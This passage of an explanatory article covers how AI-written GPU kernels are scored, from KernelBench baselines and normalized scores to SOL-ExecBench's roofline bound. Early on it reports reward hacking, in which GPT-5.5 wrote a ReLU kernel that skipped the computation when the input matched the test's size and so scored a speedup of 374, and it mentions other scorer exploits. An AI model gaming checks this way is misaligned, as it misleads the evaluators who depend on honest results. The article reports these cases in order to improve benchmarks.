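They also counted the problems that each change affected. A problem counted as affected by TF32 if TF32 at least halved some model's speedup on it, and as affected by the stricter check if that check found an error in some model's kernel that the original check had missed.

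| Level | TF32 only | Stricter check only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The pattern comes from the kinds of operation at each level. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, which take most of the running time in many Level 2 problems. Level 1 also has many simple operations that process each number separately. TF32 doesn't speed these up, but some are easy to skip when every input is between 0 and 1.

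The clearest example is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The original test inputs had no negative numbers, so ReLU left them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input as it was if its size matched the test's, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a genuine ReLU kernel otherwise. It passed the original check with a speedup of 374, the highest in the benchmark, but failed on negative inputs. Testing it with other sizes would not have exposed the shortcut, because the genuine kernel would have run. This result made GPT-5.5's Level 1 average about 6 percent higher than it would have been with a kernel that only matched PyTorch's speed.

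Some extreme speedups came from faults in the problems. Three Level 2 programs output zero for every input. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Its answers were correct, so no choice of test inputs could have ruled them out. Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems from the benchmark. Keeping them would have raised GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98.

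After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the code of these kernels, and both flagged the same six. The researchers judged four of the six to be exploits and two to be legitimate. The later discussion of reward hacking covers other exploits of kernel scorers.

### Memory use

A kernel can also gain speed by using more memory, which the original benchmark doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues recorded each kernel's peak GPU memory use and found that 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more than PyTorch did. A faster kernel that needs more memory may be useless to someone whose model already fills the GPU's memory.

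GPT-5.5 reduced memory use on 82 percent of Level 1 problems, 64 percent of Level 2 problems and 36 percent of Level 3 problems. Across the seven models, the share ranged from 61 to 83 percent at Level 1 and from 20 to 36 percent at Level 3.

Much of the saving came from fusion, because a fused kernel doesn't have to store every intermediate result. But fusion makes a program much faster only if moving data takes much of its running time. If a matrix multiplication takes most of the time, a kernel can use less memory and still be no faster.

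Other changes worsened both speed and memory use. On a small Level 3 network, Gemini 3 Flash rearranged the network's weights in advance to avoid a step that NVIDIA's library already handles with almost no overhead. Its program used 1.81 times as much memory as the baseline and ran at 0.26 times the speed.

### How much the 0.88 figure proves

The new baseline is closer to what practitioners use, but it may have been unfair to the models. One Level 2 problem has a matrix multiplication followed by four short operations. GPT-5.5 fused the four into one, but its program had a speedup of only 0.21, which means it took almost five times as long as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues say the multiplication takes most of the time, so fusing the other operations saves little. That would explain a speedup near 1, but not a slowdown this large.

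A more likely cause is that GPT-5.5's program did its multiplication without TF32. In that case, the test compared a full-precision program with a baseline allowed to use lower precision. The models may have had no indication that lower precision was acceptable, because the main test used KernelBench's standard prompt. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that the new baseline penalizes models for using NVIDIA's library for multiplications.

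Their second experiment avoided much of this problem. It used BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, and the prompt included a note to optimize for it. GPT-5.5's speedup then averaged 0.90 at Level 1, 1.63 at Level 2 and 1.12 at Level 3. Five of the seven models averaged more than 1 at Level 2. On the problem with the 0.21 result, GPT-5.5's speedup rose to 1.70.

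Fusion also helps more in BF16, because the multiplication takes less time and moving data takes up a larger share of the total. The finding that no model averaged more than 1 therefore applies to 32-bit arithmetic and doesn't rule out that models can improve on well-configured software. However, GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5 percent of the Level 2 problems in BF16, compared with 99 percent in the main test.

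The average also depends on which kernels pass the check. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only a tenth as much rounding error, GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter limit excluded 16 percent of the problems, including many on which GPT-5.5's kernels were slow. A stricter check can't raise fast_1, because failed problems stay in the denominator.

Some of the study's other limits favor the models. The baseline runs in eager mode, and Zhang and colleagues expect torch.compile to widen the gap at Levels 2 and 3. A model could also learn to pass the four fixed sets of inputs. But the largest limit works against the models, because each one wrote its kernels without running them or seeing an error message.

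### Agents that test and revise their kernels

Human engineers rarely write a kernel in one attempt, and systems that can test and revise their work have done much better. The results below use different baselines, tasks and hardware, so the speedups can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Method | Baseline | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tested by Zhang and colleagues | best of five, no feedback | PyTorch eager mode with TF32 | 0.88 |
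| Makora's fine-tuned GPT-5 | single attempt | TorchInductor | 0.81 |
| The same model in Makora's agent | repeated testing and revision | TorchInductor | 2.12 |
| Amazon's CompoundingKernel | large search by many agents | SOL-ExecBench baseline | 4.40 |

The Makora results give the most direct comparison, because they cover the same fine-tuned model with and without the full agent, against the same baseline. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 with rewards for correct and fast kernels. Their baseline was TorchInductor, the default compiler for torch.compile. In a single attempt, the model solved 77 percent of the problems in an expanded KernelBench and produced faster kernels than TorchInductor on 21.8 percent. As part of the full agent, it solved up to 97.4 percent and produced faster kernels on 72.9 percent. Makora develops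 the agent and ran the tests itself, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

Repeated revision had already improved the kernels written by a much weaker model. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to revise its kernels over several rounds. Its mean speedup over eager mode rose from 0.53 to 1.10, with failures counted as zero. The 1.10 is based on the best of 16 parallel attempts at each problem, each with eight rounds of revision. The average attempt had a speedup of only 0.40.

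The highest average comes from the Amazon system, which used Claude Opus 5.5 for all its agents and ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. In November 2026, Qu and colleagues reported an average speedup of 4.40 and a median of 3.78 on 209 public problems, timed by the benchmark's site on NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Only two of the kernels were slower than the baseline. The site also accepted a kernel as correct for each of the benchmark's 235 problems.

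The difference between speedups of 0.88 and 4.40 can't be attributed to repeated revision alone, because the Amazon system also used a newer model, a newer chip, different tasks and a far larger search budget. Its result does refute any general claim that AI-written kernels are slower than existing software.

A test against a library that specialists wrote is harder in another way. FlashInfer is a collection of kernels for running language models, and in 2026 its developers held a contest that used it as the baseline. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, used AI agents to write a kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each piece of input through only a few parts of a network. People chose the workflow, supplied references and redirected the agents when progress stalled, but they didn't write or edit the kernel code. The official evaluation measured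 a speedup of 1.71 over FlashInfer. The best entry in the track for people working with agents had a speedup of 1.68, so the new kernel was only about 2 percent faster than that entry.

A kernel's speedup, even over a strong baseline, doesn't show how much faster a whole AI model would run. *Kernel Forge* reports speedups of up to 2.83 times over eager mode on selected operations. If an operation takes 2 percent of a model's running time, a speedup of that size saves only 1.3 percent of the total. The paper's largest gains were often on operations that took little time, while the ones that took the most time often already had mature code from the chip's maker.

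*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses complete software frameworks as the baseline. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to projects such as PyTorch and vLLM. The benchmark puts each AI-written kernel into the framework and runs the whole system. On average, the models completed 18.71 percent of the tasks, and the overall speedup was about 1, meaning almost no change in speed. A speedup on an isolated kernel therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the software around it, though models newer than those tested, which included GPT-5.4, might do better.

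### Whether to freeze or update a baseline

A frozen baseline makes results comparable over time. Suppose three successive kernels each run 1.2 times as fast as the one before. Against the original baseline, their speedups are 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. If the evaluator instead makes each new record the baseline, every kernel scores 1.2 when it appears and 1 once it becomes the baseline.

A frozen baseline gradually stops showing whether a kernel is useful, because libraries improve and practitioners change their settings to suit new chips. A system can then achieve large speedups over software that nobody would choose. The original KernelBench baseline had this problem on the H200, where one line of code made many of the PyTorch programs much faster.

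A KernelBench program's running time changes with the GPU and the version of PyTorch, so freezing a baseline requires fixing the library version, settings and type of machine as well as the code. For SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA fixed the baseline's times instead. According to Qu and colleagues, it published those times but not the baseline programs, and its site measures every entry at the same clock speed. Outsiders therefore can't check how good the baseline programs are or time them on other hardware.

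For KernelBench, Scaling Intelligence Lab proposed increasing p and replacing PyTorch with more advanced baselines as models improve. Increasing p keeps old and new results on one scale, but it can't correct a baseline that is weak on some tasks and strong on others. TF32 made some KernelBench programs several times as fast and left others unchanged, so no single value of p would have had the same effect. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used an AI optimizer to produce its scoring baseline and anticipates stronger ones. It also gives each problem an estimate of the fastest time the hardware allows, which doesn't change when software improves.

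It is best to keep the old baseline for measuring progress and add a current one for judging usefulness. Zhang and colleagues scored the same kernels against both baselines, so readers can see that 1.43 and 0.88 describe the same model. If the two scores had come from separate studies, they would have looked like a decline in ability.

Evaluators can convert old speedups to a new baseline if they kept the time for each task. If the new baseline is twice as fast on a task, every old speedup on that task halves. They can't convert a published fast_1 score alone, because 40 percent could mean that two of five kernels had speedups of 1.01 or of 100. If the new baseline is twice as fast, the score would fall to zero in the first case and stay at 40 percent in the second.

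## Normalizing between a starting solution and an expert reference

Speedups put tasks on a common scale only if every task is about running time. A benchmark that also includes prediction errors and packing densities needs another way to average its results. Many benchmarks therefore fix two points for each task, the starting solution handed to the contestant and a strong solution by an expert:

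normalized score = (score − start) / (expert − start)

The starting solution gets 0 and the expert reference gets 1. An entry halfway between them gets 0.5, and one better than the reference gets more than 1. The formula also works when the objective is to be minimized, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative and the signs cancel.

For example, *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of estimating the weather from partial, noisy observations. The starting solution has an error of 1.786, and a method from a published paper has an error of 1.390. If the published method is the expert reference, an entry with an error of 1.588 scores (1.588 − 1.786) / (1.390 − 1.786) = 0.5. *RSI-Forge* instead assigns a score of 1 to a more ambitious target, an error of 1.156, so the published method scores only 0.629.

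### Seconds, speedups and logarithms

Switching from seconds to milliseconds doesn't change a normalized score, because both differences grow by the same factor. Taking a logarithm or replacing a time with a speedup does change it. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 10, a program that takes 20 seconds scores about 0.89 using times, 0.70 using their logarithms, and 0.44 using speedups.

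| Entry's running time | Score from seconds | Score from log of seconds | Score from speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 s | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 20 s | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 10 s (expert) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 s | 1.06 | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| 1 s | 1.10 | 2 | 11 |

Suppose the starting solution scores 0 and an expert solution that runs ten times as fast scores 1. If the scale uses seconds, early improvements earn most of the credit. Halving the starting time adds 0.56, halving the expert's time adds only 0.06, and even a program that took no time would score just 1.11. A scale that uses the logarithm of the time adds 0.30 for every halving. A scale that uses speedup rewards the last improvements most, so one extraordinary result can outweigh many ordinary ones.

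The right scale depends on how people will use the program. People who run it once a night care about the seconds saved. On a server that is full all day, the speedup matters more because it determines how many jobs the server can finish. A logarithmic scale makes sense if each halving of the runtime is about equally hard to achieve.

AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks, normalizes scores using the logarithm of their distance from a perfect score, as *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains. If the lower anchor is 80 percent accuracy and the expert reference is 98 percent, an entry with 99 percent accuracy has half the expert's error and gets 1.30, compared with 1.06 on a linear scale. AIRS-Bench's lower anchor is the worst score of any agent tested, so one very bad agent can raise the other agents' normalized scores.

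### From Atari games to research engineering

This kind of scale is older than language-model agents. Researchers training programs to play Atari video games had to combine results from games with unrelated point systems. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues with the usual solution, the human-normalized score, which assigns 0 to a program that plays at random and 1 to a human player.

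METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, used a normalized score in RE-Bench (2024), a set of research-engineering problems designed by experts. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *FrontierCS 2* that RE-Bench compares agents with human experts given the same time budget. A score above 1 means the agent's solution beat the reference solution. A score below 1 doesn't mean the agent did worse than the human experts, because they can also fall short of the reference within the time limit.

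Later benchmarks still use the formula. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 26 long engineering tasks, citing both Atari and RE-Bench as precedents. But it replaces the expert reference with an estimate of what current technology can achieve, and warns that its scores "are not percentages of human capability".

### When the expert is barely better than the start

The formula divides by the distance between the two anchors, so when that distance is short, a small gain raises the normalized score a lot. *RSIGym* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve themselves, uses a perfect score as its upper anchor. If the initial system solves 50 percent of a benchmark, a gain of one percentage point adds 0.02 to the normalized score. If it already solves 95 percent, the same gain adds 0.2.

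Normalizing also magnifies measurement errors when the starting solution and the expert reference score close together. If a starting program takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 9.8 seconds, a timing error of 0.1 seconds changes the normalized score by 0.5.

The Atari scale has this problem in several games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the anchors for 26 Atari games. In Boxing, random play earns 0.1 points and the human player earned 12.1, so an agent with 96.1 points gets a normalized score of 8. In Seaquest, random play earns 68.4 points and the human player earned 42,054.7. An agent that got 8 in Boxing and played Seaquest at random, for a normalized score of 0, would average 4 across the two games, or four times "human level".

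One way to limit the effect of such games is to average only the middle half of all results, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They note that a few outliers can dominate the mean, while the median stays the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games. But *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that runs of some games, including Boxing, nearly always land in the top quarter, and runs of certain others in the bottom quarter. The trimmed average therefore mostly leaves out those games, including ones that agents consistently play badly.

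It would be better to avoid tasks where the starting solution and the expert reference have similar scores when building the benchmark. RSI-Forge rejects a task unless a reimplementation of the published method beats the starting solution, and it tests whether differences in performance are larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

### Whose solution gets a 1

A normalized score of 1 means little if the expert reference is weak, perhaps because its author rushed. Researchers disagree about how good the human Atari player was. *Improving Weak World Models* calls the human scores from Mnih and colleagues "professional", Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to an average human, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, attribute them to a beginner.

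Toromanoff and colleagues scored human world records on the usual scale and found a median of about 4,400 percent. Rainbow, then one of the best Atari programs, had a median of about 200 percent, which looks superhuman. When they set the world record as 100 percent instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2 percent, and it beat the record in only two games.

This comparison disadvantaged Rainbow because its games stopped after 30 minutes, while people set the records over several hours of play. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore trained Rainbow again under a stricter procedure and let it play with practically no time limit. Its median score was still only 2.83 percent, so the time limit doesn't explain the gap. A world record is also an extreme reference because it is the best result from many people. Evaluators can use either human reference if they report who set it, but "superhuman" is misleading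 when it only means better than one player in 2015. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* still calls scores above 1 superhuman.

### Entries that are worse than the start

The scale has no lower limit. In RSIGym's index, a system that falls from 95 to 85 percent on a benchmark scores −2. If it scores 0.4 on each of the four other benchmarks, its average is −0.08, even though it improved on four of the five.

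OWE-Bench avoids this by raising negative scores to 0. The same system would then average 0.32, but nobody could tell from the average that it had made one benchmark much worse. Clipping also makes noise look like progress. If an agent's changes have no real effect and its two measured scores are 0.2 and −0.2, the average is 0 without clipping and 0.1 with it.

Negative scores matter less when an agent can measure its own progress, because it can always submit the starting solution unchanged. Clipping them is reasonable in that case, provided the report also counts the failures. Cole and colleagues report a similar count, the number of tasks on which none of a model's eight attempts beat the starting solution. It was zero for their best model, Claude Fable 5.2, and six for the weakest, Inkling.

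### The scoring rule of FrontierCS

Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCS*, clip at both ends. Their benchmark has 156 problems, of which 107 come from programming contests and 49 from computer-science research. The typical rule is:

score = 100 × clamp((value − base) / (reference − base), 0, 1)

Here "base" is a simple solution's result, "reference" is a human expert's result, and "clamp" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In one problem, a program has to discover a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers with as few queries as possible. The simple solution needs about 10,000 queries and the expert's about 6,000, so a program that needs 7,000 gets 75 points. One that needs 5,000 gets 100, the same as the expert.

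Another problem asks for a map with the right countries next to each other, drawn on the smallest possible square grid. A grid whose width in cells is six times the number of countries scores 0 points, and one whose width is 1.5 times that number scores 100. For a map with five countries, GPT-5 drew a grid 15 cells wide, three times the number of countries, and scored 67 points. On a logarithmic scale, it would have scored 50.

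Some problems are scored differently. When the task is to pack unit squares into a larger square, the best human solution gets 95 points, so a better one can score higher. In the security problems, any input that triggers the right bug gets at least 60 points, and one as short as the reference gets 80. The kernel problems also come with an expert reference, but it isn't used in the score, which is the percentage of the baseline's running time that the new kernel saves. Averaging all these scores gives a rough ranking, but an average of 50 doesn't mean that a model is halfway between the starting solutions and the expert references.

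The references also differ in strength. For a packing problem based on a contest, the reference is an improved version of the winning entry. For problems about searching large databases of vectors, the human results came from tuning the settings of standard methods. A full score of 100 is therefore probably much harder to earn on some problems than on others.

Human experts averaged 95.41 on the contest problems, while the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29.37 in one attempt without running its code. The gap is partly due to how the team chose the problems, because reviewers accepted a problem only if the human reference was significantly stronger than the best model's solution. OWE-Bench similarly excludes tasks on which a leading agent averages at least two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, and Cole and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the scores.

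In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues compared agents with experts more directly. For most of its 48 tasks, they took the code published with a research paper, deleted the paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better. The deleted code is the expert reference, and the main result is the share of runs that beat it on every measure and every held-out workload. In one video-generation task, a program has to take at most 0.96 times as long as the reference, with almost no loss of image quality.

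Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 percent of the tasks, more than any other agent. Most runs that beat the reference's overall score still failed because they missed the threshold on at least one measure or workload. If an objective combines several measures, a normalized score above 1 can similarly hide a shortfall on one of them.

### Other choices for the upper anchor

Several newer benchmarks use something other than an expert's solution as the upper anchor. OWE-Bench uses exact answers for six tasks and engineering estimates for another six. For four tasks, the upper anchor is slightly better than the best known result, such as a building design that costs 0.37 percent less. Eight upper anchors come from a model or a reference solution, and the task authors simply chose the other two. A score of 0.5 therefore means something different from task to task.

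*Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses as its reference either the strongest recorded solution or an oracle, a solution that uses information the contestant lacks. RSI-Forge's targets may also depend on such information, so even a perfect contestant might never reach 1. RSI-Forge therefore marks the published method's result separately on the scale. AI models beat that result on 68 of 120 tasks, but it comes from an AI agent's reimplementation of the method, so a model could beat it without beating the original code.

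The upper reference can also be another AI model. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives 0 to an untuned model and 100 to the version that NVIDIA trained to follow instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeatedly replacing the upper reference with a stronger model, which gave the developers a new goal each time. Each replacement also lowered the normalized score of any model whose performance stayed the same, so the report warns that averages are comparable only if they use the same references.

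Bespoke Labs, a company that builds tasks for AI agents, typically gives a strong reference solution a score of 0.5 instead of 1. This leaves half the scale for better solutions without letting scores grow indefinitely.

### Reproduced human methods in MLS-Bench

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also places the best human method at 0.5. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer. The team reimplemented at least three human methods for each task, using the same code that the agent may edit. They revised the task if a method failed to match its published performance, which makes a rushed reference much less likely.

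The worst human method gets 0. If the measure has a theoretical limit, the limit gets 1, and a curve connects these two points through the score of the best human method. Suppose the worst method has an accuracy of 60 percent, the best has 90 percent and the limit is 100 percent. An entry with 75 percent then gets 0.09, although it is halfway between the two human methods, while one with 95 percent gets 0.72. If there is no limit, the curve flattens out, and an entry that improves on the worst method by twice as much as the best human method does gets 0.8.

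In May 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported results for five models. Each could see the full code of the human methods and run up to three tests. The table shows average scores multiplied by 100. The human average is below 50 because the best method on one measure was often not the best on another.

| Contestant | After first test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
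| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The agents usually fell short of the best human method, but Claude Opus 4.6 outscored the human methods in robotics (45.6 to 41.7) and in optimization and theory (50.1 to 41.3). Three tests are also very few compared with the work behind a published method, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

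MLS-Bench also limits the number of trainable parameters in the machine-learning models that agents submit, and its scorer rejects any model over the limit. When Lyu and colleagues removed this check on vision and reinforcement-learning tasks, average scores did not consistently rise, but some oversized models beat the best human method only because they were larger. Those models would have scored above 0.5 even though the human methods had not been allowed the same increase in size.

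## Proven bounds as ceilings on the score

An expert reference shows what somebody has achieved, but a better solution may exist. A proven bound is a value that no valid solution can beat, such as a length that every delivery route must equal or exceed. People can often prove a bound without finding the best solution, and the bound still shows the most that a given solution could be improved.

### Bounds from easier problems

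The usual way to get a bound is relaxation, which means dropping a constraint and solving the easier problem that remains. The relaxed problem still allows every valid solution to the original, so its best solution is at least as good as the original's.

Suppose the courier in the toy problem no longer has to visit each restaurant before its customer. The office and the four stops of orders 1 and 2 span a rectangle 100 units wide and 200 units high, so a round trip through them is at least 2 × (100 + 200) = 600 units long. One route has exactly this length, and any route that includes order 3 is at least 2,400 units long. No valid route can therefore be shorter than 600 units, although the 600-unit route is invalid because it visits at least one customer before the restaurant.

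### The optimality gap

The optimality gap is the distance between a solution's value and the bound, usually as a fraction:

gap = |value − bound| / |value|

The best valid route was 800 units long, so its gap is (800 − 600) / 800, or 25 percent. The denominator varies by solver. Gurobi and CPLEX divide by the solution's value, as here. SCIP, an academic solver, divides by either the solution's value or the bound, whichever is closer to zero, which gives 200 / 600, or 33 percent, for the same route and bound.

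The 800-unit route is optimal despite its 25 percent gap, which comes entirely from a loose bound, meaning one well below the true optimum. On an instance too large to solve by hand, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from a loose bound and how much from a route that is too long. If a solver reports a gap of 5 percent, the reader knows only that no valid route is more than 5 percent shorter, and the reported route may still be optimal.

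### How branch and bound closes the gap

A solver has to improve the solution, the bound or both to find out which it is. Branch and bound, the standard method for problems with whole-number variables, does this by splitting a problem into cases and relaxing each one. In a small knapsack problem, for example, a bag holds 10 kilograms and the aim is to pack the most valuable selection from three items.

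| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 42 | 7 |
| B | 5 kg | 30 | 6 |
| C | 5 kg | 25 | 5 |

Each item must go in whole or stay out. If the packer could cut items up, the best choice would be all of A and four kilograms of B, worth 42 + 24 = 66, so no valid packing can be worth more. Leaving out the piece of B gives a valid packing worth 42, so the optimum lies between 42 and 66.

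| Step | Best packing so far | Best bound on what remains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the whole problem | 42 | 66 | 57% |
| Split on B: at most 65 with it, at most 62 without it | 42 | 65 | 55% |
| With B, split on A: A and B are too heavy together, but B and C fit | 55 | 62 | 13% |
| Without B, split on C: at most 60 with it, only 42 without it | 55 | 60 | 9% |
| With C but not B, split on A: A and C are too heavy, and C alone is worth 25 | 55 | 55 | 0% |

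The value of the best packing rises from 42 to 55 while the bound falls from 66 to 55. The solver found the optimal packing at the third step, when the gap was still 13 percent, and used the remaining steps to prove that nothing better existed. With three items, listing all eight selections would have been just as easy. The method helps on larger problems because a single bound can rule out millions of selections at once. Solvers usually stop slightly before the gap reaches zero, and Gurobi by default accepts a solution as optimal once the gap is down to 0.01 percent.

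### Why contest problems rarely have a useful bound

A relaxation is useful only if it is much easier to solve than the original problem and its optimum is close to the original's. Finding one can take years of research. The traveling salesperson problem has the Held–Karp bound, which is usually within about 1 percent of the optimum on large random instances. But contest authors try to write problems that nobody has studied, so those problems are unlikely to have a known bound that tight.

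In AtCoder's ahc006, every restaurant is at least 100 units from its customer, so any round trip must be at least 200 units long. This bound is proven, but it is almost useless for judging a route with 100 stops scattered over the map. Letting the courier visit the stops in any sequence would give a better bound, but choosing the best 50 of 1,000 orders would still be hard. In contests that reveal information only while the program runs, a bound that assumes full knowledge from the start is also valid, but programs probably can't get close to it. Contest organizers therefore compare entries with each other, and a benchmark such as ALE-Bench has to do the same.

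### The roofline bound for GPU kernels

For GPU kernels, the hardware itself provides a bound. A kernel has to perform some number of arithmetic operations and move some number of bytes between the processor and the GPU's main memory. The chip has a maximum rate for each. At best, both activities run at full speed and overlap completely, so the slower one determines the shortest possible time:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak throughput, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

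Engineers call this the roofline bound. NVIDIA calls the resulting time the "speed of light", or SOL, and built SOL-ExecBench around it in March 2026. In one of its problems, taken from the language model Jamba, a kernel multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It has to move about 126 million bytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds on a B200 GPU with a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds even at the peak rate, so that is the bound, and faster memory would not lower it.

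The roofline bound is also a relaxation, because it drops constraints that every real kernel faces. It assumes that arithmetic never waits for data and that the chip's small, fast memory can hold everything the kernel needs to reuse. A solver working on a knapsack problem can split the possible solutions into cases until the gap between the bound and the best solution closes, but nobody can do this for the set of all possible kernels. A kernel that takes twice as long as the bound may therefore be badly written or may already be the fastest possible.

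### Counting operations and bytes

The bound is accurate only if the operation and byte counts behind it are. NVIDIA computes these counts with a tool, and *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of it. A language model first translates the source program into simple loops, and the tool runs both versions to check that their outputs match. Ordinary code then counts the operations and bytes. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the bounds directly, it was right on 83 percent of 270 KernelBench problems but on only 38 percent of the Level 3 networks. Checking the outputs makes mistakes less likely, but a wrong translation can still pass if its outputs match the original's on the test inputs.

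The number of operations doesn't depend on how much fast memory the chip has, but the number of bytes does. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate three bounds:

- The unfused bound assumes that each operation writes its result to main memory and the next one reads it back.
- The fused bound assumes that intermediate results stay on the chip, which has unlimited fast memory.
- The cache-aware bound allows fusion but takes the real size of the fast memory into account.

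In a small example with two consecutive matrix multiplications, fusion cuts the traffic from 2.03 to 0.99 megabytes and the bound from 1.00 to 0.82 microseconds. A fused kernel that took 0.9 microseconds would beat the unfused bound without cheating. The unfused bound is therefore not a ceiling in a contest that allows fusion, even when it is the closest of the three bounds to measured times.

The choice of bound greatly affects how much room for improvement there seems to be. On KernelBench's Level 1, PyTorch's running time averages 4.3 times the fused bound but only 1.9 times the cache-aware bound. Much of the apparent room under the fused bound comes from assuming a chip with unlimited fast memory.

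This also makes the results for larger programs hard to interpret. At Level 3, PyTorch takes 54.6 times the fused bound, and torch.compile only reduces this to 47.7 times. Huang and colleagues conclude that fusing operations across whole networks is essential. That is plausible, but part of the remaining 47.7-fold gap may be impossible to close on a real chip.

### How SOL-ExecBench computes its score

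To build the benchmark, NVIDIA extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models and selected 235 problems. Of these, 94 are single operations, 82 combine several operations, 33 use low-precision number formats, and 26 come from the FlashInfer library. Most problems have 16 workloads, which are input sizes the kernel must handle. The baseline time comes from a program that runs faster than the PyTorch reference.

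With T_b for the baseline's time and T_k for the new kernel's, the score is:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline, 1 if it reaches the bound, and 0 if its output is wrong. *SOL-ExecBench* gives an example with a bound of 50 and a baseline of 100, which reduce the formula to 50 / T_k. The table compares the score with the speedup and with the share of the gap closed, (T_b − T_k) / (T_b − T_SOL).

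| Kernel's time | Speedup | Share of gap closed | SOL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The share of the gap closed, g, is the normalized score from the previous section, with the bound in place of the expert reference. The SOL score equals 1 / (2 − g). This conversion avoids large negative scores without clipping, so a kernel with a runtime of 200 still ranks above one with a runtime of 400.

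Each unit of time saved adds more to the score as a kernel approaches the bound. Cutting the time from 100 to 90 adds 0.06, while cutting it from 60 to 50 adds 0.17. But each doubling of speed adds less than the one before. If the bound allows a speedup of 10, kernels with speedups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 score 0.50, 0.69, 0.86 and 0.97. Qu and colleagues at Amazon had agents write kernels for this benchmark and used the speedup as the reward, because the SOL score flattens out as speed increases.

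### What the scores show

NVIDIA first had AI agents improve the PyTorch reference programs. With the improved programs as the baseline, the agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing 63 percent of the gap to the bound. The median was lowest for single operations, at 0.688, and highest for the FlashInfer problems, at 0.789.

The same solutions showed almost no correlation between speedup over PyTorch and distance from the bound (r = 0.10, with both on logarithmic scales). For example, if a reference program takes 100 milliseconds and the bound is 2 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 10 milliseconds has a speedup of 10 but takes five times as long as the bound. On another problem, where the reference takes 100 milliseconds and the bound is 60, a kernel that takes 63 milliseconds has a speedup of only 1.6 but is just 5% above the bound.

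Speedup is still informative despite the low correlation, since it had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of the gap closed. The SOL score had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, which *SOL-ExecBench* presents as validation of the metric. A high correlation was nearly guaranteed, because the score is a fixed function of the share closed when both use the same baseline.

NVIDIA then made the agents' solutions the baseline for later entries, so a kernel that had scored 0.732 would now score 0.5. In April 2026, *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, reported a median of only 0.56 for a system from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The score was low because the baseline was already optimized, not because the system was worse than NVIDIA's agents. The system beat that baseline on 149 of the 235 problems.

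Even with a fixed bound, the score can change when the baseline changes. As with speedups, converting old scores to a new baseline requires the kernel's time on each problem.

A distant bound also has little influence on the score. As the bound approaches zero, the score of a kernel with a speedup of s approaches s / (1 + s), which depends only on the speedup. One of Cursor's kernels, for a low-precision mixture-of-experts layer, was 39 percent faster than the baseline and scored 0.58. A bound of zero would have given the same score (1.39 / 2.39), so the score contained almost no information about the hardware limit except that it was far away.

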